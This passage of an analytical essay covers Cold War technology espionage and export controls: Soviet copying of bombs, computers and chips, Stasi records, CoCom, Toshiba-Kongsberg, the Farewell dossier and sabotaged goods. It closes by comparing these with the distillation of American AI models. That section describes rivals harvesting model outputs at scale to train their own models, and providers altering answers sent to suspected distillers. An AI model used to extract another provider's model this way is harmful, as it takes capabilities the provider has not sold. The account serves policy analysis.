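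The savings are also hard to interpret. The VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year to buy single items, or 2.5 billion over the five years, well above the 1.4 billion it recorded as saved. The programme may still have been worth the money, because the VPK may not have spent the whole fund, and the savings cover only some of the acquisitions and leave out the value of having better weapons. But Soviet managers had reason to inflate their savings, and the American officials who published the figures had little reason to play them down, because they wanted tighter export controls.

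In the most impressive case, Soviet engineers used documents on the American F-18 fighter to design radars that let their own fighters find and attack aircraft below them. Soviet officials estimated that the documents had saved about five years of development and $55 million worth of research. The engineers could adopt methods that already worked, including the mathematics for processing the radar signal, and they had an established radar industry to build the radars.

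Yet the Soviet Union took about as long as before to bring a new weapon into service, according to the American report. Its designers mostly used the time they saved to make weapons more advanced.

### The atomic bomb

The Soviet Union's best-known theft came before the VPK's big collection effort. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British delegation, worked from 1944 at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. He confessed in January 1950 to passing secrets to the Soviet Union (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that Oscar Seborer, an engineer, also passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946.

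Fuchs described implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze nuclear material until it sustains a chain reaction. He also supplied a sketch of the American bomb showing its components and main dimensions. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet programme, wrote that espionage had provided "very important guidelines". According to a review of David Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books, Kurchatov chose to follow the American route.

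The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. Holloway thinks the secrets obtained by Soviet spies saved "months or even years", according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cites estimates of about two years, which would have put the first Soviet test around 1951 without the spying.

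The estimates are modest for such detailed information because a design was only part of what the Soviet Union needed. It also had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. If engineers work on the design while others make the material, then

$$\text{time to a bomb} = \max(\text{time to design it},\ \text{time to make the material}).$$

Suppose making the plutonium takes four years, and designing the bomb at the same time takes six years without stolen documents and three with them. With the documents, the bomb arrives only two years sooner, because the plutonium still takes four years. In fact espionage helped with both tasks, since Kurchatov also copied the American choice of methods for making the material. But the documents could not supply uranium, which the Soviet Union obtained from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and mines in Central Asia worked by prisoners.

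Soviet physicists copied an American design for their first atomic bomb, but this did not leave them dependent on American designs. The United States tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested one in November 1955, using a design that its own scientists had largely worked out, and the lag shrank from four years to three. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and gave them almost unlimited resources. It also helped that a copy of a 1945 bomb was still a formidable weapon in 1949.

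### Computers

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet computers of the time came in many incompatible designs. At the end of the 1960s Soviet planners decided to work with their allies to build a family of machines that copied IBM's. They named it the Unified System (ES, from the Russian initials), and it was also known as Ryad.

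The main attraction of copying IBM's System/360 was software. A machine with the same instruction set could run the programs that IBM and its customers had spent years writing. Some Soviet engineers still objected, including Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the BESM-6, the country's fastest computer.

| IBM family | Announced | Soviet-bloc counterpart | First machines | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
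| System/360 | 1964 | first ES series | 1972 | 8 years |
| System/370 | 1970 | second ES series | about 1977 | 7 years |

These dates are only a rough measure, because machines within a family differed a good deal. But by the time the bloc's engineers had built a version of one IBM family, IBM was selling the next, which suggests that the bloc had made up little ground after a decade of copying.

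East Germany was among the quicker copiers of Western technology. By 1970 its specialists had acquired and taken apart more than a dozen Western computers, including an IBM 360, and by 1973 the state company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) cites these figures from the historian Kristie Macrakis.

American intelligence thought the bloc would have done worse without Western technology. A 1983 estimate, released as the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, called it a major factor in Soviet advances in computers and microelectronics since the early 1970s. But it remains uncertain whether a Soviet line of computers based on Lebedev's designs instead of IBM's would have fallen further behind or eventually caught up.

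### Microchips

Soviet engineers copied Western chips closely. Their KR580IK80A microprocessor was a modified version of Intel's 8080A, and they kept the 80A in the part number. They also copied a widely used family of Texas Instruments chips, and the copies went into Soviet missiles and other weapons from the mid-1970s.

Chips improved so fast that copying them was less useful. Intel introduced the 8080 in 1974. The Soviet copy was only just arriving in 1978, when Intel introduced the 8080's much more powerful successor, the 8086. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller argues that the policy of copying condemned the Soviet chip industry to backwardness, because each design was out of date by the time Soviet factories could produce it.

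A little arithmetic shows how much a delay costs. If the number of transistors on the best chips doubles every two years, a copier who is *L* years behind has chips with

$$2^{-L/2}$$

times as many transistors as the leader's. According to the American report, the Western lead in microelectronics was 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and 4 to 6 years by 1985. At that rate of doubling, Soviet chips would have gone from between 1/64 and 1/32 as many transistors as the best Western ones to between 1/8 and 1/4. This was a real gain, but the resulting chips were still far from equal.

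The report credits most of this gain to machinery. Engineers could learn what to make from a stolen chip, and the machines let them produce it. Between the early 1970s and early 1980s, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment for every step from preparing the silicon to testing the finished chips. In one year of the early 1970s, it illegally bought 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 99 furnaces.

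The report also predicted that copying chips would become harder. To copy a chip, an engineer has to trace its connections, understand how they work together and master the manufacturing steps. As chips came to have hundreds of thousands of connections, each of these tasks would take longer, and the gap would widen again.

East Germany's attempt to make a one-megabit memory chip shows how slow copying could be. On November 27, 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena, the country's leading optics company, applied to the Stasi for documents and samples. Although the Stasi had a branch office inside the company, its sources did not deliver important material until May and June 1988. A source code-named "Joker" obtained the manufacturing technology on September 3, more than 21 months after the application. East Germany presented its first chips that month but never made them in large numbers.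 Japanese companies had been selling one-megabit chips since about 1986.

Macrakis told the journal *Science*, in comments quoted by OODA Loop, that East German espionage reached its limit at this point. Earlier targets, such as polyurethane and the IBM 360, had been far smaller projects. Zatlin, who studied Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of East Germany's most capable technology spies, also blames the Stasi. He argues in *Out of Sight* (2008) that the Stasi was much better at observing than at interpreting what it observed.

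### What the Stasi's records reveal

Single cases can't show whether espionage helped an economy as a whole, because people tend to remember the great successes and failures. The economists Glitz and Meyersson studied a much broader record, the Stasi's electronic index of the scientific and technical information its informants sent from the West. It lists 189,725 items between 1968 and 1989, with the date, source and keywords for each. They assigned 151,627 of the items to 16 industries using the 2,000 most common keywords. About two thirds of those (100,279) concerned computers and electronics.

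They then compared each industry's productivity in East and West Germany. Their measure, total factor productivity, is the output left unexplained by the amounts of labour and capital an industry uses:

$$A = \frac{Y}{K^{0.33}\,L^{0.67}}$$

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *L* is the number of workers. If two factories have the same machines and staff but one produces twice as much, its *A* is twice as high. The economists measured the gap as the logarithm of West German *A* divided by East German *A*, and asked whether it shrank more in industries that had received more stolen information:

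$$\text{change in gap over 3 years} = -0.049 \times \frac{\text{items received in the previous 3 years}}{\text{output in millions of euros}} + \text{other factors}$$

The other factors include patent applications in both countries, the size of the gap at the start, and lasting differences between industries. The number of items per million euros of output had a standard deviation of about 1.4. An increase of that size went with a reduction in the gap of about 0.069 (0.049 × 1.4), or roughly 7 percent.

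The Stasi may have spied most on industries that were about to catch up anyway. To check, Glitz and Meyersson predicted how much information each industry would have received if the Stasi had relied only on informants already active in 1970. It could not easily move these informants, most of whom had technical training and careers in particular companies. With this method, the estimated effect rose from 0.049 to 0.066. They also found no significant narrowing of the gap with West Germany in any of 18 other developed countries that had not received the information.

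East German leaders also favoured some industries in ways the study could not measure, such as by assigning them the best engineers. Electronics is the most likely case, since the government invested heavily in it and spied heavily on Western electronics firms. But when the economists left electronics out, the effect fell only to 0.043, so that industry does not explain the result.

Espionage helped most where East Germany was already fairly close.

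| Industries, grouped by how far East Germany trailed | Change in gap for each extra item per million euros |
|---|---|
| closest to West Germany | −0.388 |
| second closest | −0.128 |
| third closest | −0.065 |
| furthest behind | −0.032, too uncertain to tell from zero |

The likely reason is that engineers in the closest industries had the skills and equipment to use what they received. Stasi evaluators gave their top grade to only 2.8 percent of the items they graded, but each of those appears to have had about 70 times the average effect. The grades were an imperfect guide, though, because items graded as having little value also seemed to help, while those in the middle had no clear effect.

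Estimates of the total benefit differ between versions of the study. In the 2017 version, West German productivity in 1989 was 2.9 times East Germany's, and would have been about 3.1 times without the espionage. In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Glitz and Meyersson estimate a larger effect, with East German productivity relative to West German 13.3 percent lower without espionage. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the same result as productivity about 15 percent higher with espionage than without it, and puts the returns at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The Stasi's foreign branch spent only about 31 million marks a year on operations, in a mixture of East and West German currency, though this excludes what factories spent on using the information.

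In both versions, the spying brought a large return on a small outlay but had a modest effect on the overall gap. If East German productivity was 35 percent of West Germany's in 1989, a 13.3 percent reduction would have lowered it to 30 percent. In electronics, the gap grew despite the spying, according to the 2017 figures. West German productivity was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989, but the 1989 ratio would have been about 6.6 without the stolen information.

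The study also found that industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. An increase of 1.4 items per million euros was associated with about 0.16 fewer patent applications per million, roughly half the East German average. The estimate is imprecise, and patents are only a rough measure of research. Still, the result is consistent with Macrakis's reading of the Stasi files, that stealing technology drew effort away from developing it.

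Macrakis and the economists Glitz and Meyersson have similar findings about the espionage but judge it by different standards. Macrakis calls it ultimately a failure because East Germany did not become a leader in technology. Glitz and Meyersson call it a success because the country would have fallen further behind without it. Georgia Tech quotes Macrakis as saying that the economists had "basically quantified" what she had already described in words. Meyersson told *Science* that espionage was "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

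### When copying closed the gap

A country that relies entirely on copying cannot have a shorter lag than the copying takes:

$$\text{lag} \geq \text{time to obtain} + \text{time to understand} + \text{time to produce}$$

How much the delay matters depends on how fast the original is improving. A four-year delay was tolerable for a bomb, but the 21 months that the Stasi needed to obtain memory chip technology were almost long enough for the best chips to double in capacity. Better spying can shorten the first part of the delay, but the other two depend on the copier's own engineers and factories. The American report found that Soviet engineering was weakest at turning an advanced device into something a factory could make in quantity. Much of that work relies on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down.

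A country that copies its rivals can overtake them only by doing work of its own, and the Soviet system discouraged this. Officials compared every major project with the best Western technology before approving it, and engineers had to repeat the comparison during development. This protected the state from paying for inferior designs, but it also made Western products the standard for success. The American report expected the Soviet Union to keep needing Western innovations for at least a decade, and warned that "today's adequacy will be tomorrow's obsolescence" if its technology failed to keep pace.

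Soviet tank designers were in a better position because the Soviet Union already equalled or surpassed the West in armour. They used Western technology to improve designs that were largely their own. The ministry responsible for armour and optical equipment saved more research money through the VPK's programme than any other ministry.

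## Did export controls and counterintelligence hold the Soviet bloc back?

Western governments spent 45 years trying to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, and in the early 1980s they broke up much of the KGB's technology spying in Europe. The export controls probably held back Soviet electronics, most clearly the largest computers. Nobody has measured how much delay the controls caused, because Soviet industry was also bad at using the technology it did obtain.

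### How CoCom worked

The United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949. It met in Paris, and its members eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. The members never signed a treaty. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) calls the arrangement a "gentlemen's agreement", under which each government could ignore the committee's decisions and applied those it accepted through its own laws.

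The committee kept three unpublished lists of goods that members should not sell to communist countries, covering nuclear equipment, weapons, and industrial products with military uses. Members argued most about the industrial list. A product belonged on it if people mainly used it to make weapons, if it contained know-how that would significantly help a weapons programme, or if it filled a gap that the Soviet bloc was unlikely to fill by itself.

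CoCom's members had to agree unanimously to restrict a product or to grant an exception. An exception let a company sell a listed product because it had lost its military importance or because the buyer was unlikely to put it to military use. For the less sensitive half of the industrial list, each government could grant exceptions on its own. Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* examines how the members cooperated under these rules. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) judge that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, after members had settled on a narrow embargo. During the détente of the 1970s, members granted thousands of exceptions each year. One let the American company Bryant Grinder sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. According to the National Academies, the United States persuaded its partners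 to stop allowing exceptions after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

CoCom had about a dozen permanent staff, a budget of roughly $500,000 a year and no power to punish anyone. National customs officers and police enforced the controls. Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, while the main American licensing office had 488. Exporters had to declare what the buyer would do with the goods, and the buyer's government could certify that nobody would re-export them without permission. Sweden, Austria and Switzerland did not belong to CoCom, so the Soviet Union could buy some listed goods there or have them shipped through those countries.

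A company that obeyed export controls could lose business to one that did not. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American maker of machine tools, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. American officials refused at first because the presses might help Soviet aircraft makers, then relented because France already supplied similar ones. CoCom turned the request down because France had never admitted supplying them. Cyril Bath lost the order, but the Soviet Union still got its presses. Investigators found that French companies had exported them without asking CoCom.

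The allies also had different amounts at stake. The Soviet bloc accounted for 1.7 percent of American exports, but 2 to 6 percent of the larger European countries' total trade. The American government controlled 214 categories of goods, of which only 124 were on CoCom's list. The United States alone required foreign companies to ask permission before re-exporting its products, which some allies regarded as an infringement of their sovereignty. The worst quarrel came in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to honour their contracts, and the administration gave way within months.

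### The Bucy report

In 1976 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, proposed that the controls instead target the know-how needed to design and manufacture products. The task force, led by J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, argued that "technology is not science and it is not products", but this know-how. A country that learns to make computers, instead of just buying one, can go on to build thousands and improve the design.

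The Bucy report recommended concentrating export controls on detailed design and manufacturing instructions, "keystone" equipment, and products that came with sophisticated information about how to operate or apply them. Keystone equipment meant the manufacturing, inspection and testing machines on which a whole production line depends.

Soviet experience with imported factories supports the task force's view that know-how matters more than hardware. The economist Philip Hanson, whom Lind and Mastanduno cite, found that Soviet chemical plants stayed dependent on the Western companies that equipped them. At one plant, managers made the British supplier rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and turning the valve three times counterclockwise. But the Soviet chip industry narrowed the West's lead by years after acquiring thousands of pieces of production equipment.

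But know-how is harder to list than products. In the late 1970s the Pentagon drew up a Militarily Critical Technologies List covering 15 broad fields, including software, sensors and computer networks. The list grew to 800 pages, and according to Wrubel not everything on it was militarily significant. Officials can ask whether a machine is going to a tank factory or a dairy, but the skill of making computers serves both. The Bucy report proposed aiming the controls better, but it helped to widen them. It even favoured controlling ordinary commercial computers, on the grounds that using them would improve the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on controlling personal computers that *The Economist* said anyone could buy "at a thousand different places".

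### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

CoCom's most notorious failure involved keystone equipment, software and training. John Walker, an American sailor who spied for Moscow, had revealed that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. In early 1980 a Soviet trade organisation began looking for machines that could make quieter propellers. It approached a small Japanese trading company, Wako Koeki, which took the request to Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the machines' computer controls.

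CoCom banned the sale of milling machines that could move or turn in more than two independent directions, called axes, as they cut. Machines with more axes can carve more complicated curves. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how the two companies disguised their exports.

| Equipment | Seller | Description given to officials |
|---|---|---|
| Four nine-axis milling machines, two storeys high | Toshiba Machine | two-axis machines for a civilian electricity project |
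| Computer controls and propeller-design software | Kongsberg | equipment for a simpler machine; "spare parts" |
| Four five-axis milling machines | Toshiba Machine | drilling machines |

The Soviet buyers paid $17.4 million for the nine-axis machines and $10.7 million for the five-axis ones. They also bought five years of service. Over 18 months, Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union to install the first set, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check the machines and consult Toshiba's experts. Western officials apparently noticed nothing until 1985. According to one account, a Wako Koeki employee reported the sale to CoCom after failing to blackmail the companies.

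Propellers give submarines away partly because each blade makes a pulse of sound as it cuts through the disturbed water behind the hull. The pulses form a steady tone whose frequency, in cycles per second, is

$$\text{blade rate} = \frac{\text{number of blades} \times \text{turns per minute}}{60}.$$

A seven-bladed propeller turning 100 times a minute produces a tone of about 12 cycles per second, which is low enough to travel a long way under water. Curving the blades backwards softens the pulse each blade makes, because different parts of the blade then meet the disturbed water at slightly different moments. A nine-axis machine can cut that shape accurately.

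Estimates of the damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. One Pentagon official said the sale had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to make up for it, roughly a thousand times what the machines cost. The range is too wide to establish much more than that officials considered the loss serious.

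The timing also casts doubt on the largest claims. A history of anti-submarine warfare on the Federation of American Scientists website reports that the Victor III submarine, first deployed in 1978, was quieter than the US Navy had expected. Toshiba's first machines were not in place until 1983. By then Soviet engineers had apparently quieted the Victor III's onboard machinery, leaving the propeller as one of the main sounds the Americans could use to find it. The new machines helped reduce propeller noise, and the two improvements together made the later Akula submarines very hard to track. The sale therefore probably mattered a good deal, but only because the Soviet navy had solved most of the noise problem itself.

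Toshiba blamed the French for the quieter Soviet submarines. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, an article on the company's internal investigation, reports that Toshiba's workers had seen French propeller-milling machines in the Soviet Union in 1983. An American government source replied that the submarines had become silent only after Toshiba's machines arrived, but American officials later contradicted one another about whether the propellers had become quieter before or after the sale. Lind and Mastanduno write that Toshiba Machine had refused earlier Soviet requests and changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment.

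The court's penalties were mild. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine about $15,700 and gave two executives suspended sentences. Prosecutors could charge them only over later deliveries of parts and software, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the original sale had run out. Japan's trade ministry barred the company from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of over $100 million. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company.

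Japan and Norway also tightened their export controls. Japan raised the maximum prison term for export violations from three years to five and promised to double its licensing staff, while Norway planned random checks on exporters. Members of the US Congress wanted to ban Toshiba's products. A US government paper released by the CIA opposed making such sanctions mandatory, arguing that cooperation had persuaded Japan and Norway to improve their controls and that automatic penalties might also hurt the United States.

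### Vetrov's documents

CoCom could only act on goods for which somebody might seek a licence. In 1982, the CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, said that about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services. To reduce that flow, Western governments needed to know who was collecting the technology.

Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated stolen technology for Directorate T, the agency's science and technology branch, gave them the answer. Oleson (2024) recounts that a man named Prévost, who worked with French counterintelligence, had once helped Vetrov hide an incident from Soviet officials in Paris. The French gave Vetrov the code name Farewell, and in July 1981 President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about him.

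The fullest account by a participant is *Duping the Soviets*, by Gus Weiss, an economist on Reagan's National Security Council. He writes that Vetrov supplied 4,000 documents, which named more than 200 officers of Line X, the directorate's collecting arm, and contained over 100 leads for identifying the people it had recruited. He says the documents also listed what Soviet industry had requested but not yet received.

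The CIA briefed other NATO governments, which expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. France alone expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983. Weiss writes that Line X collapsed in Europe and that the core of Soviet technology collection never recovered, but he had helped plan the response and so had reason to think well of it. The KGB must have lost years of work, since replacement officers have to find and win over new sources. But East Germany's Stasi was still obtaining Western chip technology in 1988.

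### Doctored technology

In January 1982 Weiss also proposed to CIA director William Casey that the United States supply some of the items on the Soviet shopping list, altered to pass inspection and fail later. Casey agreed, and American companies helped to prepare the goods. By Weiss's account, faulty computer chips went into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went onto a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence.

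Weiss thought the plan would work even if the KGB found out, because Soviet engineers would then distrust everything their spies brought home. In the late 1970s Soviet collectors obtained about 6,000 pieces of hardware a year. If the CIA had altered 60 of them and Soviet engineers had known that some were altered, the engineers would have had to test all 6,000 or risk using an altered one. Altering a model's answers to suspected distillers relies on the same reasoning.

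Yet Weiss also says that the Soviet side never detected the operation. If so, the general distrust he hoped for never arose, and the benefit came only from the items that failed. He gives no figures for those failures, and no Soviet record of them has become public. Such a record might not exist, since Soviet factories also produced many faulty chips and turbines of their own.

The most famous story about the operation is probably untrue, or at least greatly embellished. The American journalist William Safire wrote in a column reprinted by the Taipei Times (2004) that CIA computer sabotage had caused a huge explosion in Siberia. Thomas Reed, a former colleague of Weiss's on the National Security Council, wrote in a memoir the same year that the KGB had stolen altered control software, which raised the pressure in a gas pipeline until it blew up in the summer of 1982.

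Weiss lists the pipeline turbines among the operation's successes but does not mention an explosion. The dates are also hard to reconcile, because Weiss made his proposal in January 1982, which would have left about six months to write the software, let the KGB steal it, and have Soviet engineers install it on a working pipeline. A retired head of the KGB's office in the region told *The Moscow Times* in 2004 that the only blast he remembered from 1982 was a small one caused by bad construction. He had an interest in denying that the CIA had fooled the KGB, but nobody has produced a document or a satellite image that contradicts him.

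### Open research and the price of control

Some American officials wanted to restrict scientific publications and university exchanges as well. In August 1982, researchers withdrew roughly a hundred unclassified papers from an optics conference in San Diego after the Pentagon objected. A month later, a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, reported that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of important American technology, but that very little of it had come through universities and open scientific communication. The panel recommended leaving nearly all university research unrestricted, and argued that the United States would stay ahead more reliably by making discoveries quickly than by hiding them.

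The finding seems to conflict with the Soviet Union's heavy use of unclassified documents, including NASA's, but many such documents are engineering reports rather than university science. An engineer building a spacecraft can learn much more from a report on a tested heat shield than from a paper on the physics of heat.

Reagan adopted a similar distinction in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. It says that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and defines such research as work that scientists ordinarily publish and share. The definition excludes industrial development, design and production, so the government could still restrict the manufacturing know-how that worried Bucy. If the government needs to control a piece of fundamental research, it should classify it, which forces officials to decide in advance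 rather than object to a paper just before a conference.

Controls on products were more expensive. In the 1987 study *Balancing the National Interest*, a panel of the National Academies estimated that export controls had cost the American economy about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. The $9.3 billion was equal to about 4 percent of the country's goods exports. Most of it came from lost sales to other Western countries, whose companies could avoid American paperwork by buying elsewhere. The figure is rough because nobody can observe the orders that customers would have placed without the controls. The Toshiba scandal broke in 1987, and Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that a campaign to reform the controls had lost momentum as a result.

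### Estimates of the delay

Participants and historians have given several figures for the technology gap between the Soviet Union and the West, but most measure the size of the gap, not the effect of the controls.

| Estimate | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, 1978 | 2 to 5 years | an American lead in electronics to which controls contributed |
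| US Defense Department, 1985 | 10 to 12 years, falling to 4 to 6 | the Western lead in microelectronics, from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s |
| Roald Sagdeev, a Soviet physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, 1994 | 15 years | the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics |

The delay due to controls is a difference between two lags:

$$\text{delay} = \text{lag with controls} - \text{lag without controls}$$

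Historians' estimates of how far the Soviet bloc lagged behind the West range from 2 to 15 years, and they have to guess how much of that lag the controls caused. Mountain's figure is the closest to an estimate of the controls' effect, but he was judging his own programme and did not claim that controls explained the whole lag. Hanson, who had no such stake, concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military technology.

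Of all the Western controls, the ban on exporting large computers is the most likely to have had a lasting effect. In March 1974 President Richard Nixon prohibited the export of the most powerful American machines to communist countries, on the basis of a study that Weiss had led. Soviet leaders considered a supercomputer essential for a great power, but their engineers could not build one and, according to Weiss, their spies never obtained a design. Supercomputers are also much harder to smuggle than chips, because few companies make them and they need years of maintenance.

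The successes of Soviet spies are also indirect evidence for controls. If stolen chip-making equipment narrowed the gap by several years, blocking more of that equipment would have kept the gap wider. The Stasi's records support this inference, since East German industries that received more stolen information caught up faster.

Lind and Mastanduno nevertheless think that Soviet institutions mattered more. A Soviet factory manager had to meet a production quota, and stopping the line to install new equipment put the quota at risk. Competitors could not take the factory's customers, so the manager lost little by keeping the old process. Factories in different industries had few direct links, which made it hard to find parts and suppliers for anything new. The armed forces got the best engineers and equipment, but their inventions seldom spread to civilian industry.

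Hanson's chemical plants received Western equipment and still did not become self-sufficient. If a lack of access had been the main problem, they should have done much better. Marks (2023), who believes the Cold War controls worked well, observes that Russia after 1989 looked more like the America of the early 1950s than like the modern West. But Russia also lagged in shoes, refrigerators and housing, which CoCom never embargoed, and backwardness that broad points to the economic system.

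The effects of export controls are hard to separate from those of Soviet factories' difficulty using the technology they received, because each problem compounded the other. Suppose, for illustration, that controls let the Soviet Union obtain half of the technology it wanted, and that its factories could put only 40 percent of that to good use. The country would then be making good use of 20 percent of the technology it wanted.

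| | Factories use 40% of what they receive | Factories use all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls let half through | 20% | 50% |
| No controls | 40% | 100% |

Lifting the controls would add 20 percentage points and reforming the factories would add 30, but doing both would add 80. The other 30 points require both changes, so they can't be attributed to either one alone.

The embargo may have caused some of what looks like Soviet incompetence, because smuggled machines usually arrived without spare parts, training or a repair service. But even without a ban, the Soviet Union would have imported relatively few computers, because Nixon's study found that it could not afford many.

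## Where does the Cold War comparison hold for AI, and where does it fail?

The Cold War is a good guide to how a copier falls behind while waiting for its rival's next product, and a fairly good one to restrictions on computer chips. It is a poor guide to what a modern rival can do with what it copies, because Chinese AI developers can use copied material much better than most Soviet factories could, and a model's outputs can pass on skills that documents seldom convey.

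Writers who compare CoCom with today's controls disagree about whether CoCom worked. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". A Hoover Institution study of controls on the Soviet Union and China finds that broad controls might not help the United States compete. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Roundtable XXIV-8* (with Epstein, Link and colleagues, 2022), points out that the answer depends on what would have happened without the controls, which nobody can know with any confidence. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, published by AFSA, the American diplomats' association, acknowledges massive differences between Soviet and Chinese technology but calls the Cold War the most direct comparison available.

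### The two cases side by side

| | Soviet acquisition of Western technology | Distillation of American AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What changes hands | machines, documents, and training by people | text that a model generates |
| Cost of one more copy | the full price for a machine, almost nothing for a document | about 6 cents for a 4,000-token answer at $15 per million tokens |
| Does the holder sell it openly? | not the goods on CoCom's lists, though most of the documents were unclassified | yes, in most countries |
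| Can the holder see the taking? | seldom while it was happening | yes, but often without knowing who is behind it |
| How long it stays valuable | many years for a bomb design, a few years for a chip | months, until a better model comes out |
| The receiver's ability | excellent physicists, weak mass production | models mostly four to nine months behind the best |
| Who has to cooperate | every CoCom government | a few AI companies, and the clouds and resellers that carry their models |

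An AI provider's best advantage is that it can see every request. Its own machines write every answer, so it can record what each account received and refuse the next request. Western governments needed Vetrov to tell them what the KGB had taken, because a spy who photographs a document leaves the original in place. But an AI provider has far more to look through than CoCom did. A CoCom official examined an application for a particular machine and a named buyer, while the operators that Anthropic linked to Alibaba made about 640,000 exchanges a day.

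Text is as easy to copy as a blueprint, but a distiller can use it more directly. Soviet engineers had to understand a stolen drawing, find materials and set up a factory before they had a product. A distiller can train a model on a teacher model's answers within hours of receiving them, and can also use the same answers to train several models or sell them.

### What bomb designers could not write down

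Documents failed to convey much of what Soviet engineers needed because a good deal of engineering skill is tacit. In a 1995 study of nuclear weapons design, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and send to a stranger. Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but could not write instructions that would teach someone else to.

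MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. Designers said that a newcomer with a background in the relevant physics took five years to become useful, and that the country had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on the subject but could not put the knowledge into writing.

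The study also compares how countries developed their first atomic bombs.

| Country | What its designers had to start with | Time to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | published nuclear physics | 3 years (1942 to 1945) |
| Soviet Union | Fuchs's diagram and description of the American bomb | 4 years (1945 to 1949) |
| Britain | colleagues who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote largely from memory | 5 years (1947 to 1952) |
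| France | no foreign design, as far as anyone has documented | 5 years (1955 to 1960) |
| China | Soviet training, and shredded but legible notes on implosion | about 9 years (1955 to 1964) |

The Soviet team had a description of a working bomb and still took slightly longer to build one than the Americans who invented it. The British also set out to copy the American bomb, but they changed its design twice and filled gaps in the explosive charges with PVC tape.

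These dates are weaker evidence than they look, because each country also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, which may have taken longer than the design. The designers interviewed also had a motive to stress their own judgment, since many opposed a ban on nuclear testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge both problems. Pakistan is a better test of design skill alone. American officials said China had given it a proven design, yet Pakistani engineers needed several years to master the implosion system. Iraq bought specialised furnaces, presses and weapons-related software, and had drawn up at least five designs by 1991, but none was practical.

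MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, because it slows followers down without stopping them. They also point out that knowing a bomb can be built makes the task easier for followers. Britain's test in 1952, for example, helped convince French officials that a bomb was within their reach.

### Does distillation get around tacit knowledge?

AI developers depend on tacit skill both in the tasks their models perform and in training the models. A rival that uses distillation can do without much of the task skill, but it still needs most of the training skill.

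An experienced programmer may be unable to explain how she decides where to look for a fault, but a record of her finding a thousand faults contains those decisions. Cold War weapons designers could train only a few apprentices at a time, whereas a commercial model will demonstrate its skill millions of times to anyone who pays. Fine-tuning another model on those outputs can teach it the skill without anyone having to put the skill into words. Models may also help people learn such skills. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can infer tacit knowledge from experts' decisions, describe it, and help teach it to novices.

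The bomb study found no reason in principle why re-creating tacit knowledge should be easier than creating it, but with distillation it often is. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on reasoning traces from R1, it became far better at mathematics than the same base model trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher.

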